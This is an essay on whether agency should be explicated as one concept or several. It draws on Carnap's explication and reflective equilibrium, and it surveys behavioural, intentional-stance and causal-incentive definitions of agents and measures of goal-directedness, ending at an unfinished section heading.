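# One concept of agency or several

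## What does it mean to revise the concept of agency, and how could one concept become several?

Agency is, roughly, the capacity of a system to steer outcomes towards a goal, and an agent is a system with that capacity. Biologists, philosophers, economists and AI researchers all use the word. People and animals are the usual examples. The hard cases are organisations, trained AI models and simple devices such as the household thermostat, which has come up in the argument for decades.

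A thermostat compares a room's temperature with a setting and switches the heating on when the room is too cold. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the AI pioneer John McCarthy (1979) argued that it is sometimes correct to credit a machine with beliefs and wants, and he allowed the thermostat three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot, or all right. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the standard AI textbook, rank devices of this kind as the simplest agents, below systems that keep a model of their surroundings, pursue explicit goals or weigh outcomes by their utility. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) reviews the same ranking but excludes the thermostat, calling it "agent-like" only in a loose, metaphorical sense. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also excludes it, on the grounds that a thermostat uses its setpoint only for comparison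 and so does not meet the minimum requirements for an agent.

People who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent weigh the same facts differently. It holds a room near a target temperature, but it has no alternatives to consider. *Agents and Devices* (2018), by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, offers a reason why the case is so evenly balanced. We can describe the thermostat as a reactive device (if the temperature is below the setting, start heating) or as an agent (keep the temperature close to the setting), and the two descriptions are about equally simple.

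Ordinary usage is little help in settling the question, because English speakers mostly apply "agent" to spies and estate agents and have never had to decide whether a thermostat is one. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) may well be right that most people would not want to call a thermostat a true agent. Researchers have had to decide such cases, and they have developed more than one usage. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) notes that the conditions for agency in AI are much looser than those for human agency.

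Ordinary usage also doesn't settle whether "the thermostat" means the installed device alone or the device together with the process that created it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) imagines replacing the heater with a unit that cools. The installed thermostat would carry on as before and make a cold room colder, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the swap. The paper therefore denies agency to the installed device and grants it to the device and its creation process taken together.

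### Replacing a concept

When existing usage does not settle what a word means, we can decide what it should mean. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the standard account of this process in 1950. He called it explication, which means replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that better serves a stated theoretical purpose. His stock example, which Brun's *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (2015) examines at length, is *fish*. The everyday concept once included whales. Zoologists wanted a concept that would support more generalisations about animals, so they adopted a narrower one that excluded whales. Carnap labelled it *piscis*, roughly a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate. Zoologists replaced the everyday concept for their own work rather than discovering what "fish" had always meant, so the old concept could stay in use elsewhere.

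Carnap thought that replacing an old concept with a new one could only be more or less adequate, not correct or incorrect, because the old concept is too inexact for anything to match it exactly. He listed four criteria for adequacy.

The new concept must be similar enough to the old one that people can use it in place of the old one where it matters. It need not have the same extension (the set of things a concept applies to), as the example of whales shows. How much difference is tolerable depends on what the concept is for. Botanists count bananas and aubergines as berries and exclude strawberries, which works in botany but not in a kitchen. The new concept must also be exact, with explicit rules that give a clear verdict in as many cases as possible. Carnap asked for less vagueness than before, but Brun thinks this is too strict, because *piscis* would be an improvement on *fish* even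 if it were just as vague. The third requirement is fruitfulness, which means that one can state many laws or other generalisations with the concept. The simplicity of the definition and of those laws is mostly a tie-breaker. No formula determines how much similarity one may give up for how much fruitfulness. Brun leaves that to judgement, based on the theory in which the concept will be used.

His own example is the mineralogist's *harder than*. One first says what the concept is for, which is sorting and identifying minerals with little equipment, and which verdicts the definition must give. Diamond must come out harder than most minerals, and talc must not come out hard. One then defines mineral x as harder than mineral y if x scratches y and leaves a visible mark. Some minerals resist scratching better on one face than on another, but this flaw in the definition is minor for the concept's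 purpose. The same method for *agent* would start with a purpose, require that human beings count as agents and that falling stones do not, and then use the resulting theory to decide whether a thermostat is an agent.

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that this procedure changes the subject. It gives someone puzzled by an everyday concept a different, scientific one without resolving the puzzle. Scholars still argue over this objection, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication*. Brun partly agrees with it, conceding that explication is the wrong tool for anyone studying the old concept itself. Everyone else has to check whether the replacement serves the purposes for which they needed the original. A definition of "agent" that excluded human beings would fail that check for nearly any purpose, while one that excluded thermostats might pass for some purposes and fail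 for others.

Carnap described explication as a sequence of steps in which we clarify the old concept, introduce the new one and then assess it. His contemporary Nelson Goodman described a process that moves back and forth. To explain what justifies the rules of logic, he said that we amend a rule when it yields an inference we refuse to accept, and reject an inference when it breaks a rule we refuse to amend. Take the rule that "if A, then C" entails "if A and B, then C". From "if I put sugar in this tea, it will taste fine", the rule lets us conclude that the tea will taste fine with sugar and diesel oil. We can give up the rule, or we can accept the conclusion and keep the rule because the logic built on it is simple and covers a great deal. John Rawls later gave the name "reflective equilibrium" to the state people reach when they have adjusted their judgements about cases and their general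 principles to each other until the two agree.

Definitions of agency show both kinds of adjustment. Kenton and colleagues consider a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. A definition that looks only at what a system actually does may count the rock as an agent, because it is perfectly suited to reducing the flow of water. They treat this as a fault in the definition and keep the judgment that the rock is not an agent. Their own definition implies that a policy (the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does) is in general not an agent once it is frozen after training, although the training process that produced it is one. They admit that having to consider how a system was created may seem inconvenient, but they keep the definition and call this result an important insight.

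Brun argues that Carnap and Goodman were describing one method. Goodman presented his remarks on rules and inferences as part of his theory of definition, which he had developed in response to Carnap, but the stronger reason is that each account fills gaps in the other. Carnap officially describes a linear procedure, but in practice an attempt at a new definition often reveals an ambiguity in the old concept and sends one back to the start. Goodman's mutual adjustment allows for that. Goodman, however, said little about what makes an equilibrium worth having. A bare list of verdicts is perfectly consistent but explains nothing, so consistency has to be combined with Carnap's criteria. The combined method also has critics, and Beisbart and Brun (2024) go through the main objections in *Is There a Defensible Conception of Reflective Equilibrium?* It is a separate question whether everyone who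 follows the method reaches the same result.

The combined method also revises whole systems of concepts. Physicists introduced *temperature* and restated *warm*, *cold* and *warmer* in terms of it. *Agent* is similarly connected to concepts such as *goal*, *action*, *belief* and *environment*. Anyone who defines an agent as a system that pursues goals must also explain what a goal is, and that explanation will determine whether the number on the thermostat's dial counts as a goal. The new system need not have exactly one concept for each old word. Brun remarks that someone partway through an explication may find they need several replacements, each for its own purpose.

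### Two concepts of probability

Carnap met such a case in his own work on probability. In the first half of the twentieth century, theorists fell into two camps. John Maynard Keynes and Harold Jeffreys treated probability as a logical relation between a hypothesis and the evidence for it. Richard von Mises and Hans Reichenbach treated it as the long-run frequency of an event. Carnap thought the dispute was futile because the two camps had theories of different things.

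He called one of them degree of confirmation and wrote it c(h, e), the degree to which evidence e supports hypothesis h. The other is the relative frequency, over a long series, of one property among the things that have another, such as the fraction of a country's inhabitants with blood group A, or the fraction of throws of a die that would show an ace if the throws went on long enough. Suppose someone says that the die shows an ace one time in six, and a thousand throws then produce three hundred aces. Those throws are strong evidence against the claim about frequency. They don't affect a claim about c(h, e), because they are new evidence e′, and c(h, e′) is a different quantity. A scientist who weighs hypotheses needs degree of confirmation, while an insurer who counts accidents needs frequency. Neither concept can replace the other, but the word "probability" had been used for both.

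Carnap's division of probability into two concepts was widely accepted, but his choice of concepts was not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who thought that Carnap "did well to distinguish two concepts of probability" but had picked slightly the wrong ones. Lewis would have replaced degree of confirmation with a person's degree of belief, and long-run frequency with objective chance. So one can be sure that a concept should be split in two and still be unsure which two concepts should replace it.

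With probability, people had treated two ideas as one. Brun mentions a case in a footnote that gives a stronger reason for splitting a concept. In 1953 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Carnap set out to explicate the amount of information in a statement, and found two conditions that both seemed necessary. Under the first, the information in two statements taken together equals the sum of their separate amounts exactly when the statements have no factual consequence in common. Under the second, it equals that sum when the statements are independent. No single measure can satisfy both conditions. For two separate coin tosses, "the first coin lands heads" and "the second coin lands heads" are independent, so the second condition requires their amounts to add up. But each statement entails the factual claim "at least one of the coins lands heads", so the first condition requires that the amounts not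 add up.

Bar-Hillel and Carnap therefore kept two measures, 1 − m(A) and −log₂ m(A), where m(A) is the probability of A before any evidence. For the coins, the first measure gives ½ to each statement and ¾ to the two together, which is less than the sum. The second gives one bit to each and two bits to the pair. They needed two measures because the two jobs have contradictory requirements, not because of confusion or taste.

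### Where the revision could end

A revision of *agent* might produce a single definition, as happened with *planet*. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet orbits the Sun, is heavy enough for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and has cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets. Astronomers can apply it without first specifying their purpose.

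Revision might also produce a parametrised concept, a single definition with blanks that one must fill in, such as where the system's boundary lies, before judging whether something is an agent. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) defend such a view in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They start from four conditions (an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does to that goal) and argue that applying each one requires a prior choice: where to draw the boundary, which causal variables to use, what makes a goal meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. The choice about goals greatly affects what counts as an agent. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. Their argument is philosophical, without a formal proof, and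 they leave open how one should choose, which is a large gap because a sufficiently permissive choice would make even the rock an agent.

A third possibility is that agency becomes several concepts with a common core, as probability did. Degree of confirmation and long-run frequency obey the same arithmetic but measure different things. For agency, the core might be steering outcomes towards a goal, with each concept adding its own account of what that takes. Or the concepts might have no real core in common, as with *jade*, which chemists found covered two different minerals. Two researchers could then use the word "agent" for concepts that have little in common.

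Finally, one could stop using the word *agency*. McCarthy came close to doing this with *mind*. He saw little use in asking whether a machine has a mind, and preferred to ask when it helps to ascribe each particular mental quality to it. A researcher could likewise report that a device has a setpoint, senses the effect of its own switching and cannot choose when to act, without saying whether it is an agent.

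Monism about agency is the view that revision should end in one concept, and pluralism is the view that it should end in several, each suited to a purpose. A single definition fits monism, and dropping the word "agency" fits neither view. A parametrised concept probably fits monism too, though a pluralist can reply that a definition isn't really one concept if it counts the same thing as an agent under some settings but not others.

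Several candidate concepts of agency are already in use. Kenton and colleagues list seven earlier characterisations of agents before adding their own, and most of these fall under four notions. On the behavioural notion, a system is an agent if its behaviour steers towards a target across a range of circumstances. On the intentional-stance notion, which goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system is an agent if attributing beliefs and goals to it predicts its behaviour well. On the causal-incentive notion, a system is an agent if it would change its policy were its actions to have different effects. On the mechanistic notion, a system is an agent if it contains certain machinery, such as represented goals and a search over plans.

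## How do the behavioural and intentional-stance notions define an agent?

We can apply the behavioural and intentional-stance notions without examining how a system works inside. The two often agree, because a system that reliably steers towards a target is usually easy to predict from that target. But they can disagree about a ball released in a valley. It ends up at the bottom wherever it starts, as if it were steering towards a target, but we can predict this from gravity at least as well as from a supposed wish to be there.

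### Persistence and plasticity

In the 1940s, Norbert Wiener and other founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, described purposeful machines as ones that use the gap between their present state and a target to correct their course. Around the same time, E. S. Russell, Gerd Sommerhoff and others sought to describe purpose in living things without appealing to minds or vital forces. Two marks of goal-directed behaviour date from this period, persistence and plasticity. Fulda's *Naturalizing Biological Agency* defines persistence as the ability to reach a goal by holding to a course despite disturbances, and plasticity as the ability to reach it by changing course.

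A cheetah chasing a gazelle shows plasticity. If the gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah would have turned left, and if the gazelle had run straight on, so would the cheetah. We learn much less from the path the cheetah actually ran than from what it would have done if the gazelle had moved differently. We can test this by changing the circumstances while the goal stays the same and seeing whether the behaviour adapts. An amoeba hunting paramecia passes the same test, although it has no brain and follows chemical traces, and this is a large part of the notion's appeal to biologists.

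Fulda doesn't think persistence and plasticity are enough for agency. He calls any system that has them purposive, and reserves "agent" for systems whose goals are their own. A guided missile is purposive but not an agent, because its designers chose its target.

Alex Flint makes the behavioural notion more precise in *The ground of optimization*. He defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and that keeps doing so despite disturbances along the way.

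Flint's smallest example is a program that computes √2. It starts with a guess of 1 and repeatedly moves the guess a little down the slope of (x² − 2)², a function that is lowest where x² = 2. If someone overwrites the guess halfway through, the program carries on from the new number and still ends at √2, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. Some first guesses fail in the code he prints, although Flint writes that any number will work. A guess of 0 stops the program because the slope there is zero, a negative guess can lead to −√2, and a guess of 100 sends the numbers off towards infinity. These failures fit his wider point that every basin has an edge, and that a system pushed past it stops moving towards its target.

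The same description fits a team of builders shut in with their materials and a blueprint. If an intruder knocks down a wall at night, the builders rebuild it the next day. The description doesn't fit billiard balls in motion, because nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest, or a satellite, which stays in whatever new orbit a push gives it. The hardest case for earlier definitions was a bottle cap, which Daniel Filan proposed as a counterexample because it confines water to a small region. Flint can exclude it because the water begins in the same region where it ends, and a molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in.

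Flint applies his definition to a whole system, such as the builders together with their bricks, and doesn't require that some part of it do the optimising. A tree grows towards its full size, and will sprout again from a stump, but he thinks we can't divide it into a part that steers and a part that is steered. He therefore counts trees as optimising systems but not as goal-directed agents, which he takes to be a narrower class.

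Two of his measures help distinguish that narrower class. One is duality, the extent to which we can separate what does the optimising from what it acts on. The other is retargetability, which is high if a microscopic change would give the system a different target and leave it just as robust. Changing a few memory registers in a robot that carries a vase to one spot will make it carry the vase to another. No comparably small change makes a ball roll anywhere but the valley floor, and retargeting a tree would require editing the genes in all its cells at once. Flint suggests only tentatively that retargetability may point towards something like the concept of an agent, but a behavioural definition that excludes trees probably needs retargetability or something similar.

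Systems can meet this definition to different degrees. If a robot built to get the ball to the bottom is added to the valley, the ball will get past barriers that would have stopped it before. The definition also has a gap, because it excludes a program that finds a minimum by algebra in one step. Such a program follows no path that could be disturbed, even though it solves the same problem as Flint's program for √2.

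### Should behaviour alone decide?

People can adopt a behavioural definition for convenience, or because they think only behaviour could matter. Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, once argued for the second position. He started from two questions asked by Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, about whether advanced AI must be goal-directed and whether making it less so would make it safer. To answer them, we would use a system's goal-directedness to predict its safety and competitiveness, and Shimi held that both depend only on what the system does. Two systems that behave alike in every possible environment are then equally safe and competitive, so the concept should treat them alike, even if one is a gigantic lookup table and the other contains a little man who thinks about every move.

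John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, replied that this doesn't follow. A concept can help predict something without depending on the same things as what it predicts. An infection gives a patient a cough, and only the cough affects whether the rest of the ward can sleep, but that is no reason to define the infection by the cough. In Wentworth's view, goal-directedness is like the infection, because goals cause behaviour and behaviour causes harm. He added that things without goals, such as nuclear weapons, can be dangerous because they can make large, irreversible changes too fast for anyone to stop. So different levels of goal-directedness need not go with different levels of safety, although Shimi had openly assumed that they do.

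Shimi accepted that his argument probably failed, but he still wanted to give two systems with identical behaviour the same degree of goal-directedness. Wentworth's reply doesn't refute that position, because he criticised only the argument and said he remained open to the conclusion. I think they disagreed less than it appears, because "identical behaviour" here means identical in every circumstance that could ever arise, which is more than anyone observes.

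Without complete information, we can use a system's internal structure as evidence of what it will do next. Shimi had granted this from the start, since we usually have only source code or something like it to go on. It is still disputed whether structure is only evidence of goal-directedness or part of what goal-directedness is. A lookup table would distinguish the two views, but a table that covered every circumstance would be far too large to build.

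In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi called his earlier ideas confused and denied being a behaviourist. He kept the more modest claim that we need to know what range of behaviour goal-directed systems show, because even a structural definition would have to select structures that produce that behaviour. By then he favoured the intentional stance.

### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that it will do what it was designed to do. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. We usually predict a chess program this way. We suppose that it wants to win and knows where the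 pieces are, so we expect a good move, without tracing currents through its chips. For Dennett, being reliably predictable in detail from the intentional stance is all it takes for a system to have beliefs and goals.

The intentional stance has to be compared with the other stances, or everything would count as an agent. *Agents and Devices* points out that if we say a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it takes a parabolic path, which Newton's laws give us directly. Its opposite example is the policy network of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. The network can play at a high level without searching through future positions. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal. So a system that does no planning can still be an agent under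 this notion.

### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg turn the comparison into a calculation. In *Agents and Devices*, a device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, and an agent is a goal together with a policy that pursues it, allowing for some rate of error. They take a weighted mixture of many possible devices and another of many possible agents. Let M_d(h) be the probability that the device mixture gives to a record of behaviour h, and M_g(h) the probability that the agent mixture gives to it. If we start from even odds, Bayes' rule yields:

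P(agent | h) = M_g(h) / (M_g(h) + M_d(h))

One test used a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device explanation is that the triangle chooses each step from its previous step and the kind of cell in front of it, which allows about 10¹⁴ different rules, while the agent explanation is that it is heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device explanation by more than a hundred million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent explanation by roughly nine hundred to one. The triangle didn't have to be efficient to count as an agent. On one run it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon when 36 would have been enough, and it still qualified because that balloon was hard to reach by accident.

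Whether something counts as an agent depends on which explanations we consider. One triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned back for another. If each agent had to keep a single goal throughout, the device explanation was more probable, but once agents could switch goals, the agent explanation was much more probable. A triangle that moved at random was judged 92 per cent likely to be a device. Neither the agent mixture nor the device mixture predicted its movement well, but the two probabilities have to add up to one, and the device mixture predicted it slightly better.

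The result also depends on how we weight the possible explanations. If we weight every computable device by the length of its program, so that shorter programs count for more, some of the devices will be programs that take a goal and calculate how to pursue it. The agent explanation can then beat the device explanation by at most a fixed amount, set by the length of such a program. If we also penalise devices for computing time, but don't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, the problem reverses and everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising agents to compensate. They don't regard this dependence on the weights as a defect, because they present the result as an observer's subjective probability, shaped by that observer's background knowledge.

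### Goal-directedness in bits

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett, but they compare the goal-based explanation with pure chance instead of with a device. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing uniformly among its options.

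We begin with a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. We don't know how competent the system is, so for every average utility that it could achieve, we take the most random policy that achieves it. Choosing the most random one avoids any assumption beyond the goal and the level of success. This gives a family of policies running from hopeless to perfect. We then pick the member q that best predicts the system's actual policy π:

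MEG_U(π) = max_q E_π [ Σ_D ( log q(D | o_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

The sum runs over the system's decisions D. For each decision, o_D is what the system observes and n_D is the number of options. E_π is the average over what the system actually does.

If a mouse can smell whether cheese is on its left or its right and goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time, the best predictor in the family assigns probability 0.9 to that choice. The predictor's average score is 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47, while a uniform guess scores log₂ ½, which is −1. The difference is about 0.53 bits. With two equally available options, this difference is always 1 minus the entropy of the mouse's choices, so it ranges from 0 for a mouse that flips a coin to 1 for a mouse that never misses. MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, which gives about 0.28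 bits.

Doubling every utility leaves the score unchanged, as it should, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. A system always scores zero for a goal that it cannot affect. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options, so ten two-way choices allow up to ten bits, and raw scores from problems of different sizes should not be compared. Strangely, a mouse that runs away from the cheese 90 per cent of the time also scores 0.53 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the performance is to be an accident, and they note that one could attach a minus sign to the scores of systems that do worse than chance.

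If we don't know the goal, we can take the highest score over a class of utility functions. MacDermott and colleagues compared this with the score for the official goal in a small grid world with a cliff along one edge. They widened the target area from one square to four and measured policies that were optimal for each version. The score for the official goal fell as the task became easier, because more policies succeed at an easy task and success is therefore weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best-fitting goal stayed high because the policies always went to the nearest target squares, so they looked strongly directed at those squares in particular.

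### Goals that fit any behaviour

A well-known difficulty with inferring goals from behaviour is that a constant reward fits any behaviour, because if every outcome is equally good, whatever a system does is optimal. Both measures avoid this problem because they measure prediction, and a constant reward predicts nothing. Under MEG, the most random policy that earns a constant reward is the uniform guess itself, so the score is zero.

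Tailor-made goals cause more trouble because, as *Defining optimization* notes, whatever happens, one could claim that the system was optimising for exactly that outcome. Shah met the same problem in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, which proposes that a system is goal-directed if we can predict what it will do in new circumstances by working out what best achieves some goal. He wanted "human well-being" to count as a goal and "follow this particular policy" not to, but he admitted that he had no theory that would separate them.

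The formal measures have partial remedies. Orseau and colleagues' measure can give complicated goals less weight. MacDermott and colleagues' measure lets us restrict goals to variables that exclude the system's own actions, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of acting exactly as it does. They therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text output would tell us little.

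Even with sensible restrictions, behaviour does not determine a system's goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through an intermediate one, it scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the distant one. If a system can affect next week's result only through tomorrow's, for example, we cannot tell from the score which of the two it wants for its own sake. Behaviour does not determine competence either, since a mouse that avoids cheese may dislike it, or may want it and be systematically wrong about where it is. Stuart Armstrong has pointed out more generally that, without some assumption about how a system turns goals into actions, its behaviour is compatible with any goal. A high score is therefore better evidence that a system has some goal than that it has a particular one.

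### The novice and the laptop

Shah has a different objection to definitions based on our best model of a system. For many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it pursues some goal. If that made the laptop a worrying kind of agent, those people should worry about their laptops taking over the world. He concludes that "we predict it best by giving it goals" can be a statement about our ignorance, meaning that we know so little that even a poor goal-based model is the best we have, or about the system, meaning that a goal-based model predicts it accurately and precisely, including in new situations.

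Only the second reading gives a useful concept of agency. It excludes the laptop, because supposing that the laptop hates her doesn't help its owner predict when it will freeze. Of the formal measures, the calculation in *Agents and Devices* is open to Shah's objection, because an observer with no good device models will too readily conclude that she is looking at an agent. MEG avoids the objection by using chance as the baseline for every observer. However, a better mechanical explanation never lowers a MEG score. If we treat a stone's direction of fall as a choice between up and down, the stone gets the maximum score for having the goal of reaching the ground.

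### Is goal-directedness in the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples are weak objections to MEG. In one, the mouse is in a grid with no cheese, and they object that random wandering is then indistinguishable from the pursuit of cheese. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. MEG gives zero in the first case, as they concede, and also in the second if every move leads to the same result. Zero is a reasonable score if we read it as absence of evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues say we should. The examples do show that the score does not separate having a goal from having an opportunity to show it.

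The problem of granularity is more serious. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might or might not still go for cheese that it could only eat tomorrow. We can always make a goal more specific by adding another condition, and Rajcic and Søgaard see no general way to decide which version a system is pursuing. They also add a second mouse. Each mouse's best move now depends on what the other will do, so the simple causal model behind MEG no longer applies. Game theory offers methods for such cases, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

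Rajcic and Søgaard think that looking inside a system does not easily reveal its goals. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to identify each network's task from its raw weights. These classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, since sorting points into two groups is a goal only in a very thin sense, and Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the classifiers may be at fault. They conclude that measurements of goal-directedness reflect how well a system fits the model we use to describe it. They don't reject such measurements, but they would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations with several agents.

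Dennett had faced a similar objection, that beliefs and goals are useful fictions if they exist only from a certain stance. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, replied that a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. One of his examples is the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Small clusters of cells called gliders travel across the grid. The rule applies only to individual cells, but anyone who tracks the gliders can predict a great deal without computing every cell at every step. Dennett thought that beliefs and goals are real in this way. Like centres of gravity, they are not extra objects alongside the physical ones, but people who ignore them miss a real pattern.

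Robert Nozick asked about beings who could predict us from physics alone and so would not need the intentional stance as a shortcut. *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* discusses Dennett's reply that they would still fail to notice something real. For example, they could foresee every finger movement with which a stockbroker places an order, without seeing that many other movements would have placed the same order. They would be missing something very close to plasticity, so here the intentional-stance and behavioural notions rest on the same facts.

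This answers part of what Rajcic and Søgaard say. A city's population density depends on where we draw its boundary, but once we have drawn it, the density is not a matter of opinion. Similarly, once we fix the variables and the class of goals, the mouse's 0.53 bits are a fact about the mouse. Dennett's reply doesn't tell us which variables to choose or help with granularity. He accepted that two rival interpretations might fit a creature's whole history equally well, and that no deeper fact would then decide between them.

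Most ties in practice are less final, because they hold only for the behaviour we have seen so far. A mouse that has only met yellow cheese may be after cheese or after anything yellow, and both goals get the same score until the mouse meets something else yellow, such as a lemon. MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour in the situations the system actually meets, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that we might tell true goals from spurious ones by changing a system's circumstances and seeing how its behaviour changes, as Kenton and colleagues do.

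## How do the causal-incentive and mechanistic notions define an agent?

Kenton and colleagues' causal-incentive notion defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would charge something different if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe does not, because it would stay as it is if the pipe were wider. To test a system, we have to change what its actions lead to and see whether it behaves differently, rather than only watch it in its usual surroundings. The mechanistic notion also requires looking inside the system, because two systems that adapt equally well can contain quite different machinery.

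### Changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues state their definition in terms of causal graphs. A causal graph has a node for each variable, and an arrow from one variable to another if the second depends directly on the first. In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), its choice affects where it ends up (X), and where it ends up affects whether it gets some cheese (U, which is 1 if it does and 0 if not). The graph is D → X → U.

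These arrows leave out how one thing affects another. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it meant to with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. To include facts like these, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a second node, its mechanism, which stands for the rule that fixes how the variable depends on the ones before it. The mechanism for X is the slipperiness p, the mechanism for U is the cheese's likely whereabouts q, and the mechanism for D is the mouse's policy. (In this sense a mechanism is a rule in the model, and has nothing to do with the machinery of the mechanistic notion.)

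If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese either by keeping its footing when the cheese is on the right or by slipping when the cheese is on the left. The probability of success is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and going left succeeds the other 30 per cent of the time. If we move the cheese so that it is on the right only one time in ten, the odds reverse, and a mouse that knows this will go left. Ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way has the same effect, and making both changes sends the mouse back to the right.

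| Moves as intended (p) | Cheese on the right (q) | Success going right | Success going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 30% |

Some changes are too small to show whether a system adapts. If q falls only from 0.9 to 0.6, going right is still better, by 55 per cent to 45, so the mouse has no reason to switch. A system that does not respond to one change might respond to a bigger one, so a failure to adapt is weaker evidence than a success.

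The mouse also has to know about the change. One way to ensure this is to put it in the grid repeatedly under the new conditions and let it learn. Kenton and colleagues treat a change to a mechanism as one that lasts through all these trials, and they measure the policy once the mouse's habits have settled. A change to an ordinary variable affects a single trial after the habits have settled, as when somebody picks the mouse up and drops it in the left-hand square. The mouse can't prepare for this, so its policy stays the same.

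Most causal modelling assumes that mechanisms don't respond to one another. For example, the law relating altitude to air temperature is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. The mouse's policy breaks this assumption because it changes when p or q changes. Kenton and colleagues in effect find agents by looking for such exceptions.

### Finding decisions and goals by experiment

The mouse adapts to both the ice and the cheese, but it wants only the cheese for its own sake. To separate the two, Kenton and colleagues first find the arrows between mechanisms. They hold everything fixed except two nodes, vary one, and draw an arrow if the other changes. For the mouse, this gives arrows to its policy from the mechanisms for its position and for the cheese.

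They then cut connections and see which arrows remain. If we give the mouse the same chance of cheese wherever it ends up, it stops adapting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to getting cheese. Nothing comes after the cheese in the graph, so there is no later connection to cut, and the mouse keeps adapting to the cheese as long as its choices make a difference. If we then make its choice have no effect on where it ends up, it stops adapting to the cheese too.

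An arrow is terminal if it remains when we cut the outcome off from everything after it and disappears when we cut the choice off from its effects. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility (something valued for its own sake) if a terminal arrow leads out of its mechanism. Unlike MacDermott and colleagues' score, this method can separate means from ends, but it requires someone to be able to carry out the experiments.

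Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct graph under some strong assumptions. Every agent must choose the best policy available whatever changes we make, and must never switch between equally good policies without a reason, but a real mouse meets neither requirement. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds the decisions if the outcome matters enough to the agent and our changes are large enough to alter its best policy. However, it may also find decisions that aren't there.

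The procedure can also miscount agents. If a human and a robot assistant share a utility, it assigns all their decisions to one agent. If each of two agents affects only the other's utility, it can miss one of them. Kenton and colleagues report both failures and leave them for later work.

The results also depend on which variables we include. If we leave the cheese out of the mouse's graph, its position becomes the utility, and the mouse appears to want to be on the right for its own sake. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision or a utility is relative to the choice of variables, and Abel and colleagues say something similar about agency in general. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that we know how to measure and change.

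That advice is hard to follow for mechanisms, because real systems don't come already divided into variables and mechanisms. For example, it is unclear whether the spinal reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot stove is a policy. The reflex wouldn't change if heat suddenly became harmless, but people might have evolved a different one if heat had always been harmless. One way to draw the line, based on the repeated trials, is to count whatever changes from trial to trial as a variable and whatever stays the same as a mechanism. This works for a mouse that learns slowly, but less well for people, because a person can abandon a policy after a single surprise, and other people plan around that possibility.

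### What an agent has reason to influence

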